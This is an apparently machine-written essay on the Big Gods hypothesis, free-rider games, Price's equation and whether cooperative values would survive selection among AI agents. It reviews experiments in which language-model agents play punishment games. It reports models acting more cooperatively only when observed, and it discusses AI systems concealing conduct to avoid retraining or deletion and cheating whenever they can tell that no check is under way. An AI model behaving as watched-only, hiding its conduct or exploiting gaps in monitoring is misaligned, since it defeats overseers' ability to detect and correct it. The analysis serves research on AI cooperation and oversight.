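# Moralizing religion and the values that survive competition among AI systems

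## The inference from religion to AI, and the ideas it uses

A moralizing religion is one whose gods or cosmic forces reward or punish people for how they treat one another. Examples include Christianity and Islam, whose God judges the dead, and religions with karma, which attaches consequences to conduct without a judge. The psychologist Gervais notes that most past religions probably had no all-powerful, morally concerned god, yet most believers today worship one. One explanation for this change, the Big Gods hypothesis, is that belief in powerful gods who watch and punish people helped societies of strangers grow and hold together. On this view, these societies did better than their rivals, and their gods spread with them.

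If that is right, a creed that requires people to make sacrifices for others can win a competition. AI systems also compete, because companies and users copy and alter the systems that serve them and drop the rest. More and more of these systems also act as agents that deal with one another. If moral creeds won out among human societies, should we expect prosocial values to win out among competing AI systems? That depends on why the creeds succeeded, a question that ideas from economics and evolutionary biology can help answer.

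### The free-rider problem

Many things a group needs, such as defence or clean water, benefit every member, including those who didn't help provide them. Each member therefore does best by leaving the work to others. Economists study this free-rider problem with the public goods game. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes a version in which ten players each receive twenty tokens a round. Each player keeps as many as she likes and puts the rest into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.3 to each player, whether or not that player contributed.

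A player who keeps a token gets 1 from it. If she gives it away, each of the ten players, including her, gets 0.3, for a total of 3. If everyone gives all twenty of their tokens, each player ends the round with 60, and if nobody gives, each ends with 20. But a player who keeps all her tokens while the other nine give theirs ends with 74. Whatever the others do, she is 0.7 better off for each token she keeps, so players who care only about their own earnings all give nothing and finish with a third of what they could have had. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* that the same problem arises whenever a contribution grows in the fund but returns less to the giver than she put in.

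Real people give more than nothing. In a meta-analysis of 27 studies cited in *Aging and wisdom*, players gave 37.7% of their tokens on average. Alsobay and colleagues found that 7,100 participants playing under 360 sets of rules gave 73%, perhaps because many of the games let players chat or started with the tokens already in the fund. Contributions often fall as the game is repeated, though. In the experiment in *Justine Effect*, they fell from about 11 Czech crowns in the first round to about 3 in the sixth. When players could fine one another, contributions began at about 11 crowns and ended slightly above 12.

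Fines can increase cooperation without making a group more successful, because both the person who imposes a fine and the person who receives it lose money. In the first wave of the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, fines raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the tokens, but group earnings, measured against what full cooperation would have brought, fell by 11%. The effect varied widely with the rules of the game, and in some settings fines made groups much richer. Supernatural punishment is the harm that believers expect from a god, spirit or force when they break a rule. On the Big Gods hypothesis, it deters people with less loss to the group, because no neighbour has to give anything up to carry it out.

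### Selection without genes

The game explains why free riders do well in a single group over a few rounds. Explaining what happens to a whole population over many generations also requires an account of how behaviour spreads. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that caused those different rates (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change.

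The conditions are very general. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and wrote that a cultural one would work as well as a genetic one. Selection also does not require scarcity, because two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The "individuals" can be whole populations, and then the conditions describe how one population comes to make up a larger share of a species than another.

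Beliefs can meet all three conditions. People in one valley believe in spirits who care only about receiving sacrifices, while people in the next believe in a god who punishes theft. Children learn these beliefs from their parents, and converts learn them from missionaries. Congregations also differ in how much they grow or shrink. Scholars call the resulting change cultural evolution. Their models usually assume payoff-biased imitation, in which people copy the behaviour of those who earn more.

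Natural selection describes religions less closely than it describes bacteria. In *The Cultural Evolution of Religion*, Bulbulia, Geertz and colleagues (2013) name two sources of design in cultural systems besides selection: people are selective about what they adopt, and they innovate on purpose. A learner can take half a creed from her mother and half from a neighbour, then improve on both. Culture is therefore inherited, but imperfectly, and much religious change may have nothing to do with competition between creeds.

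Lewontin also complained that biologists had plenty of theory about selection among units larger than the individual but almost no direct evidence of it. The Big Gods hypothesis is a claim about that kind of selection, because a god who makes his followers generous seems to put any one follower at a disadvantage among cheats.

### Change between groups and within them

A cooperator always does worse than the free rider beside her. How, then, can cooperation spread by selection at all? The clearest answer uses an equation that George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, published in the early 1970s. In the form that *The Price equation program* (2018) gives for a population divided into groups, it reads:

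Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p̄ is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and p is their share in a particular group. That group's fitness, w, is its growth relative to the average group, and Δp is the change in p within the group. The first term is a covariance that gives the change due to selection between groups, and it is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The second term is the average change within groups, weighted by w.

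In this example, there are two groups of ten people. Group A has eight cooperators and group B has two. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10, which can stand for offspring or, on the cultural reading, for the number of people who copy that person. As in the token game above, each cooperator gives up 1 to create 3, which all ten members of the group share equally. Groups then grow in proportion to their members' resulting fitness. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* makes the same assumption when it applies Price's equation to contributors and non-contributors.

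| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Each member's share of the common product | 2.4 | 0.6 | |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 11.4 | 9.6 | 11.04 on average |
| Fitness of a free rider | 12.4 | 10.6 | 10.96 on average |
| Total fitness of the group | 116 | 104 | 220 |
| Cooperators afterwards | 78.6% | 18.5% | 50.2% |

Within each group, a free rider does better than a cooperator by exactly 1, so the cooperators' share falls in both groups. Their share of the whole population still rises from 50% to 50.2%, because group A, which has most of the cooperators, grows more than group B. In the equation, selection between groups contributes +0.0164 and change within groups contributes −0.0145, for a net gain of just under 0.002.

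If each group instead has five cooperators and everything else stays the same, the groups grow equally fast, the between-group term is zero, and the cooperators' share falls to 47.7%. The cooperators behave exactly as they did before, so the different result comes entirely from how they are grouped.

The result depends entirely on who is grouped with whom. In the first arrangement, the average cooperator belongs to a group that is 68% cooperators, herself included, while the average free rider belongs to one that is 32% cooperators. With a benefit of 3, that gap of 36 percentage points is worth 1.08 to the cooperator, just over her cost of 1. With these payoffs, cooperators gain only if the gap exceeds one third, which is the cost divided by the benefit. If one group has seven cooperators and the other has three, the gap is only 16 points and cooperators fall to 48.8%. *Designing cultural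 multilevel selection research for sustainability science* sets out a general inequality of this kind, which compares the ratio of cost to benefit with the share of variation in the trait that lies between groups.

This makes group selection, the change that occurs when some groups grow, last or attract imitators more than others do, somewhat less mysterious. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that biologists argued for decades over whether altruism evolves because it helps relatives or because it helps groups, and that Price's equation largely settled the matter by showing that the two accounts divide the same total in different ways. In both accounts, help has to go disproportionately to those who also help for altruism to evolve.

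The gain in the example would not last if the two groups stayed sealed. The cooperators' share falls every round in both groups, and their share of the whole population can never exceed their share in the more cooperative group, so it must eventually fall too. For cooperation to keep spreading, something has to keep the groups different from each other. Cooperators might leave to found new groups, newcomers might conform to local custom, or members might drive out free riders. Religions have done all of these things.

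Price's equation also doesn't predict anything by itself, because it is an identity, true by definition of any two populations one compares. Gardner reports that critics have likened it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. In the example, the predictions came from the assumptions about costs, benefits and growth, and the equation sorted the result into two parts. Applying a lesson from religion to AI therefore requires corresponding assumptions about AI.

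### Who gains when a value survives

Fitness in this arithmetic is a count of copies, not a measure of happiness or wealth, so a creed that impoverishes its followers can still have high fitness if enough people adopt it. Philosophers of biology distinguish between a replicator, which is copied, and an interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and does well or badly there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains. When a religion spreads, the belief is the replicator and the believer or congregation is the interactor.

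A value may survive because it benefits its bearer, because it benefits the bearer's group, or because it spreads easily even though it benefits nobody. A merchant who believes in honest weights keeps her customers. A man who believes he must die for his city gains nothing from the belief if he does die, though the city may. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't pass it on spreads without helping the sender or the sender's friends. It has a transmission advantage, which means it tends to be copied regardless of any good it does.

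Real creeds mix these. Bulbulia and colleagues caution that in religion, what helps an individual may differ from what helps a group, and that cultural inheritance virtually guarantees that traits of no use to the group will evolve alongside useful ones. A creed's success is therefore weak evidence that it made anyone cooperate. If belief in hell spread mainly because frightened parents teach it to their children, its history is no reason to expect AI systems to cooperate, though it would be a reason to expect catchy ideas to spread among them.

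A prosocial disposition is a tendency to give something up so that others gain, as when a player puts all twenty tokens into the fund. It is parochial if it extends only to one's own group, so that the player gives all twenty tokens when playing with fellow believers but none when playing with strangers. An exploitative disposition is a tendency to gain at others' expense by free-riding, deception or force, as when a player urges everyone to give generously and then keeps her own tokens.

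Selection between groups gives no reason to expect wide prosociality rather than parochial prosociality. Because fitness is relative, a group can get ahead just as well by shrinking its rival as by growing. Suppose each of the ten "cooperators" in the worked example instead paid 1 to destroy 3 of the other group's fitness and created nothing for her own. Their share of the population would rise from 50% to 50.25%, slightly more than the true cooperators reached. Average fitness would fall from 10 to 8, whereas cooperation raised it to 11.

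### The inference in four steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument from religion to AI runs as follows.

1. Moralizing religion spread partly because it stabilized cooperation.
2. It did so by mechanisms that do not depend on human minds.
3. AI systems are under selection in which those mechanisms operate.
4. So prosocial values will tend to survive among them.

The first step is a causal claim about history. It fails if societies grew large by other means and adopted moral gods afterwards, or if the creeds spread for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The word "partly" makes the step easier to defend but weakens the conclusion, because whatever was due to other causes doesn't support the inference to AI.

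The second step looks strong as far as the arithmetic goes, because nothing in the worked example requires the cooperators to think. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* reports the same logic in an experiment on cooperators that destroy themselves by helping. When the population was divided into groups of similar make-up, the sum of the two Price terms was negative, and theory predicted that the cooperators would die out. When the division was so fine that most groups contained only one type, they persisted. The crossover came at an average of about 1.5 individuals per group, so the sorting has to be extreme when helping destroys the helper.

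But religions acted on people through shame, fear of punishment, and admiration for people who made sacrifices, rather than through calculation. Whether the second step holds depends on how well such influences can work on AI systems without these emotions. A reputation system for software agents can work without shame, but the threat of hell plausibly works only on something that can be afraid.

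Cooperation may evolve even without selection between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* counts among the questions for evolutionary biology whether group selection is needed to explain cooperative dispositions or whether selection among individuals is enough. When parties deal with each other repeatedly and remember each other, honesty can benefit the honest party directly. Beren (2026), in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, bases a hopeful view of AI largely on this idea. The talk starts from the worry that fierce competition among vast numbers of AI systems would eliminate every value except the drive to get resources and multiply. Beren answers that human kindness, loyalty and even anger at cheats came out of fierce competition, because individuals who band together overpower those who fight alone. Other animals evolved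 cooperation independently, so a society of many AI systems might also develop it, and perhaps values similar to human ones.

Beren's conditions are that the parties have roughly equal power, have something to gain from trade, and can communicate, remember past dealings and deal with cheats. They must also be unable to calculate in every case whether cheating would benefit them, since on this account a rule like "do not steal" is a shortcut for creatures who cannot make that calculation. AI systems could fail to meet several of these conditions. One might become far stronger than the rest, or two might merge instead of trading. They might also be able to calculate when cheating would benefit them, and Beren grants that cooperation could then continue with nothing behind it that a moral philosopher would recognize as a value. Religion, by contrast, kept good conduct together with the commitment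 that produces it.

For the third step, Lewontin's conditions are easy enough to find in the AI industry. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism, fine-tuning and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as reproduction, and changes of architecture or training data as mutation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that selection can act on the culture of AI agents as well as on the agents, and that their prompts can change much faster than genes do. But *Task Ecologies* defines fitness as performance on a range of benchmark tasks, and a model can rank first on those without ever having a partner to help or cheat. This kind of selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions but has no between-group term.

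The third step therefore requires selection in a setting where cooperators do better because they interact with other cooperators or earn a good reputation. People can create such a setting. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* describes how selecting whole groups, as animal breeders and sports leagues sometimes do, gives members a shared fate, so they benefit from helping one another. A firm does much the same when it keeps or scraps entire teams of AI agents based on each team's results. If it instead ranks the agents within each team and copies the top one, it favors free riders.

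Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth establishes less than it seems to, because it doesn't specify who counts as "others". The cooperating group might be the agents of a single company, or AI systems in general, excluding people.

### The opposite reading

By the same reasoning, we should expect exploitative dispositions to win where there is no sorting, memory or punishment, because the five-and-five case is then the normal one. In a July 2025 talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways good values can lose. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than some alternative they would all prefer, as in an arms race. The free-rider problem is of this kind, so all the parties have a reason to want a solution, including whatever religion did to solve it.

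The other way, which is harder to guard against, is that some competitor may have values that make it stronger. Carlsmith's example is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. It can burn a whole galaxy's resources for a slight gain in speed, a trade that any agent with a use for those resources would refuse. No one can bargain with it, because it likes the race. In milder, less speculative cases, an agent that will not lie is at a disadvantage against one that will, and so is an agent that has to protect fragile human beings. Carlsmith leaves open how realistic locusts are. If they are realistic, the history of religion is little help, because a shared moral code works on parties who stand to gain from sharing it.

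Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, describe a case between the hopeful and gloomy readings. They start from Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems that can drop their scruples when it helps them may outcompete systems that cannot. In their model, people meet in random pairs, and each person chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do the same. Nobody can tell which type anyone else is, so when conditional cooperators are rare, they all defect out of caution. Both types then do equally well, so selection favors neither.

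Next, each person can choose an AI to act for her, and the other side can see the choice. One AI is "moral", which here means only that it cannot defect. A conditional cooperator who meets it knows she is safe and cooperates, so the constraint is worth having. But a selfish person also knows that it cannot defect, and exploits it. As the moral AI succeeds, cooperation rises, but selfish people also earn more, so their share of the population grows. Conditional cooperators, the people who wanted the moral AI, become rarer until nobody wants it any more. The population ends with fewer cooperative people than it had at the start.

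Cooperative people lose out here because partners meet at random, just as they do when each group has five cooperators. Ao and Wu then let people refuse a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. This creates an equilibrium in which both types adopt the moral AI and refuse anyone who has not. Everyone earns the same, so the selection against cooperative people stops. This is only one of several equilibria, and in some of the others selfish people still earn more.

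## Being watched and punished: believers and AI agents

In the ten-player token game, a player who keeps all twenty of her tokens ends up 14 tokens richer than if she had given them, whatever the others do. Suppose the group hires an inspector who checks one player in ten and fines anyone who gave nothing. A player who cares only about her own earnings will contribute only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

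With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 140 tokens to deter players, but no player ever has more than 74. The group therefore has to inspect more often, and somebody has to pay the inspectors.

Now suppose the player believes that a god sees every token. She thinks detection is certain, so any penalty worse than losing 14 tokens is enough to deter her, and the group needs no inspector. If she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the god exists, the penalty has to exceed 140 tokens again. But a god can threaten more than the loss of tokens, and the threat of illness, a child's death or an eternity in hell could deter her even if she has considerable doubt.

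The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and colleagues built the Big Gods hypothesis on this idea. As *Religion and Morality* summarizes their argument, people in small communities know one another and easily notice a cheat. Modern states have police cameras, identity cards and computer records. For several thousand years in between, many people lived among strangers, where a free rider could stay anonymous, and belief in a watching god made up for some of the missing surveillance. (Whether such gods appeared early enough to do this is a matter of dispute among historians and anthropologists.)

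A fine leaves a cheat poorer, so fewer people copy her under payoff-biased imitation, where people tend to copy high earners. If she faces only a divine punishment that never arrives, she ends up 14 tokens richer than the believer beside her, and others will copy her unless they take her next illness for the punishment. Supernatural punishment therefore works only through what believers expect. Within a group, selection disfavors the belief, just as it disfavors cooperators, so the belief must give groups that hold it an advantage over other groups or spread in some other way.

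If the account is right, people who expect a god to watch and punish them should cheat less even when no human could catch them. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* describes earlier research that offers some evidence of this among students. Those who believed most strongly in an angry, punitive God tended to cheat least on an academic task, while stronger belief in a comforting, forgiving God went with more cheating. The deterrence formula predicts this, because forgiveness lowers the expected penalty. But these are correlations, and strict parents might raise children who both believe in a punitive God and cheat less.

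### Reminding people of God

Researchers can't assign people a religion at random, but they can remind some people of God and not others. The psychologists Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan did this with a word puzzle in 2007. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) describes their study and reports an attempt to repeat it. For the puzzle, participants received ten sets of five jumbled words and had to drop one word from each set and make a sentence out of the other four. Half the sets contained a religious word. Psychologists call this technique priming, because it is meant to bring an idea to mind without the person noticing.

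Each participant then received ten one-dollar coins and decided how many to leave for an anonymous stranger, a task economists call the dictator game. Those who had solved the religious puzzle left $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 for those who had done no puzzle. A second experiment added a puzzle with neutral words and another with words about secular moral authority. The religious and secular words both raised giving above the neutral level. Even taken at face value, the study suggests that thoughts of God are one of several reminders of authority that can increase giving.

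Shariff and colleagues later pooled 92 similar experiments, including 25 that measured some kind of prosocial behaviour. In those 25, religious reminders raised prosocial behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations, or by 0.18 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Non-religious participants did not seem to respond. Van Elk and colleagues then applied two other corrections to the same data. One largely matched the original estimate, and the other left an effect indistinguishable from zero.

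Gomes and McCullough reran the 2007 study as a preregistered experiment with 650 participants. People who had solved the religious puzzle gave $4.28, and people who had solved the neutral one gave $4.49. Shariff and Norenzayan replied that the test was unfair because the neutral group had given away 45% of its money, compared with 14% to 33% in earlier experiments. They argued that reminders of God can do little to increase giving among people who already share almost equally.

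That was a reasonable objection, and Billingsley and colleagues designed their study to address it. They moved the game online, where participants could be surer that nobody would identify them, and cut the stake to a dollar. In their first experiment, people who solved the neutral puzzle gave 27 cents, well inside the earlier range, and people who solved the religious puzzle gave 26 cents. In a second experiment, participants could also take money from the stranger, which left more room for selfishness, and the religious puzzle again made no difference.

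The same researchers also tried an open reminder. Some participants wrote for five minutes about God and their religion, while others wrote about the objects in their homes. In the first experiment, the religion group gave 32 cents and the other group gave 27, a gap that could easily have been chance. Across both experiments, writing about God had a small but reliable effect, though only on religious participants. Writing about God lets people guess what the researchers hope to see, but the team excluded anyone who voiced that suspicion. Neither experiment supported the idea that a reminder works better on people who see God as punishing.

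So a hidden religious word probably does not make people more generous. This removes what looked like the best causal evidence for the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence against the mechanism. The formula depends on a standing belief, and someone who is sure that God sees everything doesn't need a puzzle as a reminder, nor will a puzzle make an atheist fear hell. Religious participants in the first online experiment gave about 9 cents more than the others, with or without a reminder. A standing belief could explain that gap, but generous people may also be more likely to be religious.

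### Thirty coins and two cups

American students and online workers are also a narrow sample for a theory about the last several thousand years. *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (Purzycki and colleagues, 2016) studied the question in eight societies. The public data from the project's first wave, described in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, cover 591 people. *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 2,228 people. The sites included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villages in Fiji and Vanuatu, the Tyva Republic in Siberia, and towns in Brazil and India.

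The researchers' main tool was a game in which people could cheat without anyone being able to prove it. As *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) describes it, a player sits alone with thirty coins, two cups and a die with only two outcomes, such as black and white. In one version, the first cup is for the player and the second is for an unnamed person of the same religion who lives far away. Before each roll, she chooses a cup in her head. If the die comes up black, the coin goes into the cup she chose, and if it comes up white, it goes into the other one. She does this for every coin, and the researchers pay out whatever is in the cups.

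Only the player knows which cup she had in mind, so she can change her choice after seeing the die. An honest player will put about fifteen coins in each cup, but about one time in ten she will get nineteen or more for herself by chance, so nineteen coins don't prove that a player cheated. But a hundred honest players would almost never average sixteen or more for themselves. The game can therefore measure how much a group bends the rule when no human can catch any individual cheating, which is when belief in a watching god ought to matter.

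In the 2016 study, people who rated their god as more knowing and punishing put more coins in the stranger's cup. UBC's *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature*, a university summary of the findings, reports that belief in divine punishment seemed to explain the result, while belief in divine rewards could not. That fits the student data, in which belief in a comforting God was not linked to greater honesty.

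Lang and colleagues also used a dictator game, in which players divide ten coins as they like, so that the results would not depend on one set of rules. The total at stake was about a day's local wage. Bendixen and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier studies, describe the result as a small but robust link between believing that a god watches and punishes people and giving coins to a distant fellow believer.

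### Which strangers, and which gods

The coins in these results went to people the players would never meet, so cooperation extended beyond family and neighbours. One version of the game tested this directly by labelling one cup for a local believer and the other for a distant one. Favouring the local cup is a kind of partiality, though some players may have thought it was right, since many moral codes put neighbours first.

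But the distant strangers shared the player's religion. Other versions of the game had a cup for someone of a different religion, and the pattern was not consistent there. Sharing with outsiders varied from site to site, according to LEVYNA, the Czech research laboratory where Lang works. The results suggested that moralizing gods may encourage cooperation with outsiders where the groups are not hostile to each other. A god who watches how believers treat one another can thus support a prosocial disposition that is large in scale but still parochial, which is enough for selection between groups.

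Lang and colleagues also asked people how much their god cared about theft, lying and murder, and the answers did not consistently predict how they played. This was less expected, because on the Big Gods hypothesis a god who doesn't care about these offences has no reason to punish them. Answers to the same questions had not reliably predicted play in the 2016 study either, although the university summary lists a moralistic god among the factors associated with generosity.

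The questions may have been poor, since people might agree that their god dislikes murder without ever thinking of him in that way. Bendixen and colleagues therefore used lists that participants had written, in their own words, of what angers their god, and counted the share of items that involved harming or helping other people. If a god's moral concern mattered, players with a larger share of such items should have been fairer to the distant stranger. At four of the sites, including the Hadza and Mauritius, a person whose list was entirely moral was about 5 percentage points more likely to put a given coin in the stranger's cup than someone who listed no moral items. Even those estimates were compatible with almost no effect, and at other sites the difference was around zero. Players who believed that their god knows a great deal still tended to play more fairly, as did, to a lesser extent,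 those who believed that he punishes.

At each site, the researchers had chosen a god whom local people already regarded as concerned with how they treat one another. The analysis therefore compared people with somewhat different pictures of a moral god, and it could not show how they would have behaved under a god who cared only about sacrifices. This weakens one reading of the results, that being watched affects behavior and the moral code adds little. Bendixen and colleagues also suspect that the games were too artificial, since people may not know whether a god who is angry about stolen cattle cares about coins and cups.

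All of this evidence is correlational. Honest people may imagine a stricter god because they are strict with themselves, or a village with effective courts may teach both honesty and fear of divine punishment. Bendixen and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of their participants, but say their estimates are causal only if their assumptions about what else to adjust for are right. The few field studies they cite on this question have conflicting results. Townsend and colleagues found that reminding the Ik of Uganda of supernatural punishment led them to give more to a needy, anonymous member of their community. Ge and colleagues found no clear link between belief in supernatural punishment and charitable donations, and attributed large-scale cooperation to reputation instead.

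The Ik experiment is stronger evidence than another correlation would be, because the researchers controlled who received the reminder. But it covered only one community, and the reminder was about a punishment that people there already believed in. Together with the coin games, it makes a modest effect on behaviour among fellow believers fairly plausible. It doesn't show that the effect was ever large enough to decide which societies grew.

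### Fining language models

The deterrence formula doesn't include fear or faith, so it should apply to any agent that can compare an expected loss with a gain, including a language model. Real penalties are a sensible first test, because an agent that ignores an actual fine is unlikely to be deterred by an imaginary one.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave models a public goods game that researchers had already run with people. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token in the common fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player. In the version with punishment, players see what the others gave and can then assign penalty points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. A player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up with 12 more than if they had contributed them, so four points, which cost the punishers 4 tokens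 in total, cancel the gain.

People respond strongly to this threat, but the models, all from the Qwen 2.5 family, did not. The table gives the average contribution in the last round. Model size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in earlier experiments | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
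| Model with 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Part of the reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, so the penalties rewarded free-riding. Some people also punish high contributors, and a common explanation is that free riders are taking revenge on those who fined them. The models showed almost no sign of revenge. Where the pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been fined. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead, but its contributions still fell slightly. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" instead of a punishment made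 no consistent difference.

Teo concludes from another test that the models recognize a type of game and retrieve a habit that suits it, without working out what they stand to lose in a particular round. The largest model gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, which looks like concern for the future. But when the prompt said that a round was the last, so nothing done in it could have later consequences, the model still gave its usual amount at all but one of the settings. An expected penalty would do little to deter an agent that works this way.

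These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and they come from one family. Teo notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. A model that can work out when cheating is safe can presumably also work out when a fine would outweigh the gain from cheating, so fines might well deter it. Teo's figures may also understate how often the agents punished, because the software recorded no punishment when it could not read an agent's answer about whom to punish.

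Two studies from 2025 seem to point the other way. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents, all running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, played a game in which two groups of four eat out and split the bill. Ordering the cheap meal counts as cooperation because everyone shares the cost of an expensive one. Each agent had one of four strategies. "Reluctant cooperators" order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, then cooperate for good. "Easy-going cooperators" always order the cheap meal and never punish. "Cooperator-punishers" order the cheap meal and punish those who order the expensive one. "Moralists" do the same, but also punish anyone who fails to punish.

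After each meal an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and might adopt the other's strategy. The probability of switching was

1 / (1 + e^−(other's score − own score))

so an agent with an equal score switched half the time, and one that was 3 points behind switched about 95% of the time. This is payoff-biased imitation in a precise form. When the researchers left the model to decide how much a punishment should hurt, reluctant cooperators came to dominate, in one case by the second meal. When they fixed the damage at three or six times the punisher's cost, reluctant cooperators died out, and moralists, cooperator-punishers or a mixture of the two replaced them.

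The result gives some support to the claim that penalties must be large enough, but it is weak evidence about how models respond to punishment. There were only six runs. The prompt included the instruction to cooperate after a punishment, and the agents always chose the meals their strategies required. A fixed formula then determined which strategies spread. The reluctant cooperators died out because they scored low, which could also have happened in a population of simple computer programs.

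Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, used simple programs for the part of their study that tested punishment. Ten agents fished from a shared stock that regrew between rounds, and they could inspect one another and punish anyone who took more than the group's limit. When the researchers switched punishment off at the fifteenth step, the agents soon overfished and the stock collapsed faster. Stronger penalties generally helped the group survive as long as the fish regrew at a moderate rate.

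When the researchers replaced the programs with language models, they instead varied whether groups could see how successful their peers were and whether they could vote on a shared rule. Groups that could do neither lasted 16 rounds on average, out of a possible 50, while groups that could only vote lasted 27. The experiment didn't measure what punishment adds among language models, but the effect of the vote suggests that a shared rule helps. Teo's agents had no agreed rule about how much to give, and several of them punished the most generous player. A religion tells its followers what counts as an offence as well as threatening to punish it, and AI agents may also need to know what counts as an offence before penalties can help.

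Penalties can change a population's behavior through deterrence, when agents expect a penalty and change their conduct to avoid it, or through selection, when penalized agents do worse and others stop copying them. Selection works without foresight or belief, as long as the penalty is real, and it can favor any behavior the penalty enforces. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson acknowledged this in the title of the 1992 paper behind the restaurant experiment, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. A god who exists only in the minds of believers can deter them but can't impose the real penalties that selection requires. The 2025 experiments mostly demonstrate selection, so they support the use of real sanctions among AI agents but provide little evidence about the mechanism that moralizing religions are supposed to have used.

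### Models in public view

Being watched can change behaviour even without a threat of punishment. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, looked for this effect in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Groups of ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. In some groups each agent learned what every other agent had given, and in others only the group's average. Some groups also contained one or two simple bots that gave everything they had in every round.

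In the anonymous groups without bots, contributions tended to decline, by about 3 percentage points of an agent's wealth per round in the baseline estimate. Making contributions public roughly cancelled the decline, and so did adding one generous bot to an anonymous group. The effect of publicity resembles what a believer expects from a watching god, but publicity both made each agent visible to the others and let it see exactly what they were doing. An agent that copies generous examples, or gives more readily when it can see that others are contributing, would give more in public even if its reputation had no influence on its choices.

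Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict what the others would give and compared the prediction with the agent's own contribution. With bots in the group, agents tended to give less relative to their predictions, as if they were relying on the bots to contribute. GPT-4.1, however, gave more than it expected from others when contributions were public and two bots were present. Hu and colleagues call this a chameleon effect and suggest that training on human approval has taught the model to look good in front of an audience.

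They then moved every agent to a single round with nine strangers, no bots and no record of past contributions. Agents from generous groups did not, on the whole, give more than agents from selfish ones, and GPT-4.1 generally gave very little. It looks as if the agents cooperated only when others could see what they gave. Yet the GPT-4.1 agents that had played in public with two bots still gave more than other GPT-4.1 agents, which is hard to explain if they had been acting for an audience. The agents kept their summaries of what they had come to believe about the game, and these may have preserved some of the earlier cooperation.

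That detail matters for the comparison with religion because a watching god is supposed to stay with believers when they leave the village. In this experiment, a short text had a similar effect, at least for one model and one more round. However, the text described other players and contained no threat.

### What a believed-in watcher requires

A watcher can deter an agent the way a god deters a believer only if the agent believes in the watcher. A prompt can state that someone is watching, and the restaurant experiment shows how faithfully a model can act out an instruction. But the agent may follow the statement as part of its role and stop acting on it when the context changes, as most of the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment lost their cooperative habits. Human belief in God usually rests on years of upbringing and the company of other believers. Training might give a model something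 equally lasting, but none of these experiments tested this.

The agent also has to care about the penalty. People in the coin games were playing for a day's wages, and people who fear hell have much more at stake. The tokens in Teo's game bought nothing. A model may treat them as worth having because its instructions say so, or because people in its training data value money, but if it is indifferent to them, a fine ten times larger won't change its behavior. Retraining or deletion might be a more serious threat to some systems, depending on what they want. But a system that wants to avoid them also has a reason to hide its conduct from the people who could impose them.

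The hardest requirement is that the agent be unable to find out whether the watcher is real. Suppose a company checks one in ten of its agent's tasks. If the agent can't tell which, a penalty of more than ten times the gain from cheating will deter it from cheating on any of them. If it learns to recognize signs of a check, and the chance of a check falls to one in a hundred when those signs are absent, the penalty has to exceed a hundred times the gain. If it can identify the checks perfectly, no penalty will deter it from cheating on the other nine tasks.

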